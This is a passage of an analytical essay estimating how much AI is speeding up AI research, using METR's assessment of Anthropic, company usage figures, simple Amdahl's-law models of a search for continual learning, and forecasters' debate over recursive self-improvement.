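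AI research has some advantages over mathematics. Even when an idea fails, the training run produces a score that shows how close it came, which most failed proofs don't provide. A company also doesn't need to be certain that every change to its training recipe helps. If four out of five do and the fifth does little harm, the recipe still improves. And a better training method is useful as soon as somebody confirms that it works, while a solved mathematics problem may not be. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although one of them was a theoretically faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly.

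The mathematical results are most useful as evidence on whether models can come up with something that isn't in the literature, which TasteVal couldn't settle. They aren't needed for short experiments with a clear score, because the best models already match experts on TasteVal. They provide very little evidence about experiments that take months, because nothing in mathematics resembles waiting half a year to learn whether an idea worked.

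### What is left of the objection

The mathematical results most weaken the claim that models lack novelty. Critics can still say that models haven't founded a field, but they can't say that models only repeat known results or always fail where experts have failed. Saying that models recombine existing ideas isn't enough either, because the random walk was a recombination and it solved the problem.

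Lack of continual learning mattered less than Gwern's comparison with amnesia suggested, at least in mathematics. A typical October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary use, and the much longer Riemann proof could rest on machine-checked steps. An objector would now have to argue that the search for continual learning needs experience that nobody can write down and check. That is plausible for long training experiments, but no mathematical result can test it.

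The mathematical results depended little on sample efficiency. The models had already been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and a proof needs no new data from the world. The results are therefore compatible with models learning from examples far less efficiently than people do.

The evidence on research judgment is mixed. METR quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Ruthenis's explanation, that a person quietly picks out the good ideas along the way, doesn't fit that account. But METR also warns that a simple prompt can hide expertise in choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In the October exercise, the model failed to produce a result on about nine problems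 in ten. That failure rate was acceptable because each attempt used so little computing. A company with 4,000 ideas for continual learning, each needing a six-month test, would have to choose among them much more carefully.

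## How much faster the search becomes

AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others, so the time saved depends on how much of the search each part takes up. Nobody knows these shares for continual learning or any other candidate. The next two subsections therefore use invented numbers to show which guesses matter.

### A ten-year search

Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to find the missing capability, spending half of that time on coding and analysis, 30% waiting for experiments, and 20% on judgment that requires the missing capability. Suppose also that AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster and the experiments 1.5 times faster, but doesn't help with the judgment.

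| Part of the search | Years without AI | Speedup | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and analysis | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Waiting on experiments | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Judgment | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole search | 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

If each part of the search takes a share f of the original time and becomes s times faster, the acceleration factor is 1 divided by the sum of f/s over all parts. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine.

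Coding has the largest speedup in the table, but even making it instant would save only another six months. Either doubling the speed of judgment or raising the experiments' speedup from 1.5 times to three times would save a year, leaving 3.5 years. If judgment never gets any faster, it will still take two years however much the other steps speed up, so the search can't become more than five times faster.

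The objection is much stronger if judgment takes up most of the time. If it takes 80%, and the rest is divided in the same proportions as before, the same AI help would shorten a ten-year search only to 8.6 years.

The 1.5 speedup for experiments is probably the easiest number to dispute. A six-month test takes six months whoever starts it, but a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, and TasteVal's best model needed less than half the expert's computing. A speedup of 2.3 would shorten the whole search from 4.5 years to 3.8. But more experiments also produce more results to interpret. If this stretched the two years of judgment to three, the search would take 5.5 years instead of 4.5.

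### Adding doubt about the objection

The timing of a discovery is uncertain. A simple model assumes that the search has the same chance of success every year and would take ten years on average without AI. If AI speeds up the search by a factor of A, the chance of success within five years is 1 − e^(−5A/10), which is about 39% without AI (A = 1) and 67% at 2.2 times the speed.

The objection might also be right. If there is a 30% chance that AI gives no help with this particular search, the estimate becomes 0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 39%, or about 59%. Changing one input at a time gives:

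| Input | Value used | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait without AI | 10 years | 36% (at 20 years) | 81% (at 5 years) |
| Acceleration factor, if AI helps | 2.2 | 49% (at 1.5) | 72% (at 4) |
| Chance that AI gives no help | 30% | 50% (at 60%) | 67% (at 0%) |

The length of the unaided search matters most, although the debate is mostly about the other two numbers. A range of 5 to 20 years isn't excessive, since Ruthenis's forecast for the missing approach was 5 to 15 years. Anyone who argues at length about whether AI can do research but takes the ten years from a gut feeling has guessed the most important number.

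The calculation also assumes that AI will stop improving. If the acceleration factor started at 1.5 and rose by 0.5 a year, five years would contain 12.5 years' worth of searching, and the 67% would become 71%. On the other hand, the calculation uses a constant yearly chance, but later years of searching will be less productive than the first if researchers try the most promising ideas early.

### What METR found at Anthropic

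The best outside measurement of the acceleration factor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

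The main figure comes from AECI, an index Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, then began rising by about 29 points a year after October 2025. METR estimates that the new pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

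Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a bigger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Using 1.7 instead of the invented 2.2 gives a 57% chance of success within five years, or 52% after allowing for a 30% chance of no help.

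Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version leaves out the evidence for that too.

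A single human idea can also produce a burst of progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. Reasoning models are a weaker explanation for Anthropic's figures, because the first ones came out in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, and so should have made the earlier pace look faster.

Many people who follow the field closely had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump in the spring followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that hard to believe. This might be partly why METR saw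 no clear acceleration in the public algorithm series.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, and METR thinks the company's July models had plausibly crossed it already (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

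### What the companies count

AI companies' reports mostly measure how much their researchers use AI. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Patel reports that agent use by the heaviest tenth of users among its researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

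OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In the ten-year search, that work is the part with a speedup of 1.

The agents' performance also varies by task. In November they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A single "coding speedup" of ten, as in the invented example, hides these differences.

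Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how computing power is allocated. The 26% figure for work led by Claude comes from the first of these measurements. If that work had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times faster. METR's figure is 1.7, so either AI also saves people a lot of time on the work they still lead, or the share of work led by AI has grown quickly since August, or METR's figure is too high.

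Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, another widely quoted figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models all put the gain to research as a whole from coding agents alone above a factor of two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

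People do different work when AI makes some of it easy, so estimates of time saved can overstate the benefit. If an agent can draw a chart in a minute, a researcher might produce twenty and appear to save a lot of time, but without AI the researcher would have drawn only two. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use. The formula for the ten-year search can also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster.

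### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI is doubling Anthropic's overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.)

Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

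Finding those methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery in a common economic model is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing. Doubling the rate with the same computers then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, so sustaining it takes even more labour. Cotra's rough answer is a tenfold speedup, and Anthropic's staff informally put their own at about twelve.

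That means ten times faster at everything, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed in the outside world. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and often wait for one another. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used much the same definition and called it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a factor of four.

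Cotra inferred the tenfold figure from METR's results, so it isn't additional evidence for them. It also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. But the calculation is a useful warning that even a lot of help may speed up a search only a little if experiments don't get faster.

The twelvefold speedup that staff report can't be applied directly to the ten-year search, because it doesn't separate judgment from other work. Staff may be averaging a fiftyfold speedup on code with almost none on choosing problems. If researchers became ten times faster at judgment as well as coding, the search would take 2.7 years instead of 4.5.

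### Why a new idea may not come any sooner

AECI mostly measures tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. It could keep rising at 29 points a year while models remained as bad as ever at learning on the job, because little in the index measures that ability. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and Lorica makes the same point about messier real work.

Another problem, separate from what the index covers, is that Anthropic's research as a whole involves a different mix of work from a search for one unknown method. We can illustrate this with two invented projects that get the same AI help as before, with speedups of 10, 1.5 and 1.

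| Project | Coding and analysis | Waiting on experiments | Judgment | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving an existing training recipe | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Searching for a new way to learn | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.7 |

A company that did mostly the first kind of work could truthfully report a threefold acceleration even if its search for continual learning went less than twice as fast. These shares are guesses, but it seems right that the search would speed up less than the company's work overall, because tests of continual learning may take months and nobody has written the specification that would let agents do the choosing.

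The company might also put its agents on other work. Improving a recipe reliably produces results within weeks, and the agents are good at it, so a manager with a fixed number of GPUs has good reason to use the GPUs for that. Making ordinary research more productive could therefore take GPUs away from the search for something new, at least for a while.

Faster ordinary progress helps the search indirectly. It produces better models, and TasteVal's results suggest that better models choose better experiments. It also brings in money for more computers. If the missing method is a long series of small improvements, as Patel thought in 2025, the difference between the two projects in the table may largely disappear.

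### Apples within reach

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, builds a simple model based on comparing AI agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach higher, so a company should pay for agents first and go back to paying people once the next apple would cost more from an agent than from a person. A better AI model is like a taller picker, so the cycle repeats when one comes out.

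Cunningham thought agents in March 2026 could advance a typical optimisation problem about as much as a month of professional work would before they stalled. That month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by around 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them but didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

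Under this model, a real speedup can still be misleading. Suppose agents do four months of a team's work in their first week, then find nothing more until the next AI model is released. Measured over that week, research is about 17 times faster. Over a year, the team makes 16 months of progress in 12, so research is only 1.3 times faster. Progress at a large company would still look smooth, because new AI models arrive every few months, people use AI in their own work between releases, and each human discovery gives agents new things to adjust. A steady factor of 1.9 on AECI is therefore compatible with agents that repeatedly stall.

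When a single method is missing, whether it is within reach matters far more than how many discoveries are within reach on average. If each new generation of models had a 10% chance of bringing the method within reach, five generations would give a 41% chance in total. Running ten times as many copies of each generation would leave that chance at 41%, whereas a faster search always helps in the constant-chance calculation.

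But the stalls may be getting shorter. METR's speedrun agents soon ran out of improvements, while Prime Intellect's best agent, which had an easier starting point, was still finding them after a week. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Some improvements also make the next model better at finding improvements, and the most optimistic forecasts depend on how strong this effect is.

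### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed those forecasts on Patel's podcast in late November. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

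Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating all of AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot after that, and that limitations of current AI, such as needing too much data, will "melt away relatively quickly". This is almost the same as the first argument made in the debate.

The forecast has changed a lot in a few months. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, define this as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers without any humans than the world's best human team without any AI. After METR's assessment, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They estimated that the AI-driven speedup was about five months ahead of the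 scenario in *AI 2027*. Most of this change is based on one company's index and a guess of 80%, which is limited evidence for such a large revision.

Erdil doubts the feedback loop more than the usefulness of AI. In this loop, better AI uses a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data more efficiently to make still better AI, and this repeats until something like ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil thinks the available evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years.

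Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling in research speed takes a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, researchers who are now twice as fast finish the second in nine months and the third in less than seven. If each takes three times as much work, they need 18 months and then 27. We can't yet tell from METR's figures which case applies, because they cover one year, AI was probably not the main cause at the start, and training compute grew throughout.

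A fixed supply of computing power also makes an explosion much harder in the ten-year search. For that search to fit into six months, its three years of experiments would have to go at least six times faster, even if coding and judgment took no time. Choosing better experiments might provide some of that speedup. Shorter tests might provide more, if anyone finds short tests of continual learning.

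The objection applies at an earlier stage than Erdil's doubt, because Kokotajlo's loop can't start until research is fully automated. Full automation seems possible if the system lacks only sample efficiency, since designing an efficient learner doesn't mainly require being one. But if the system lacks the judgment to run a long project, people still have to supply it, and feedback among the other parts can't remove the limit this puts on speeding up the ten-year search.

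Other forecasters fall between the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Kokotajlo and Erdil don't consider 20% and 50% very far apart, and agree that a plan is needed in either case. They differ far more on what happens without an explosion. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves people plenty of time to use AI assistants to find whatever is missing. But Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, which is close to the test of learning that Patel proposed. How much beating a game would show about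 sample efficiency depends on how much practice the system gets first.
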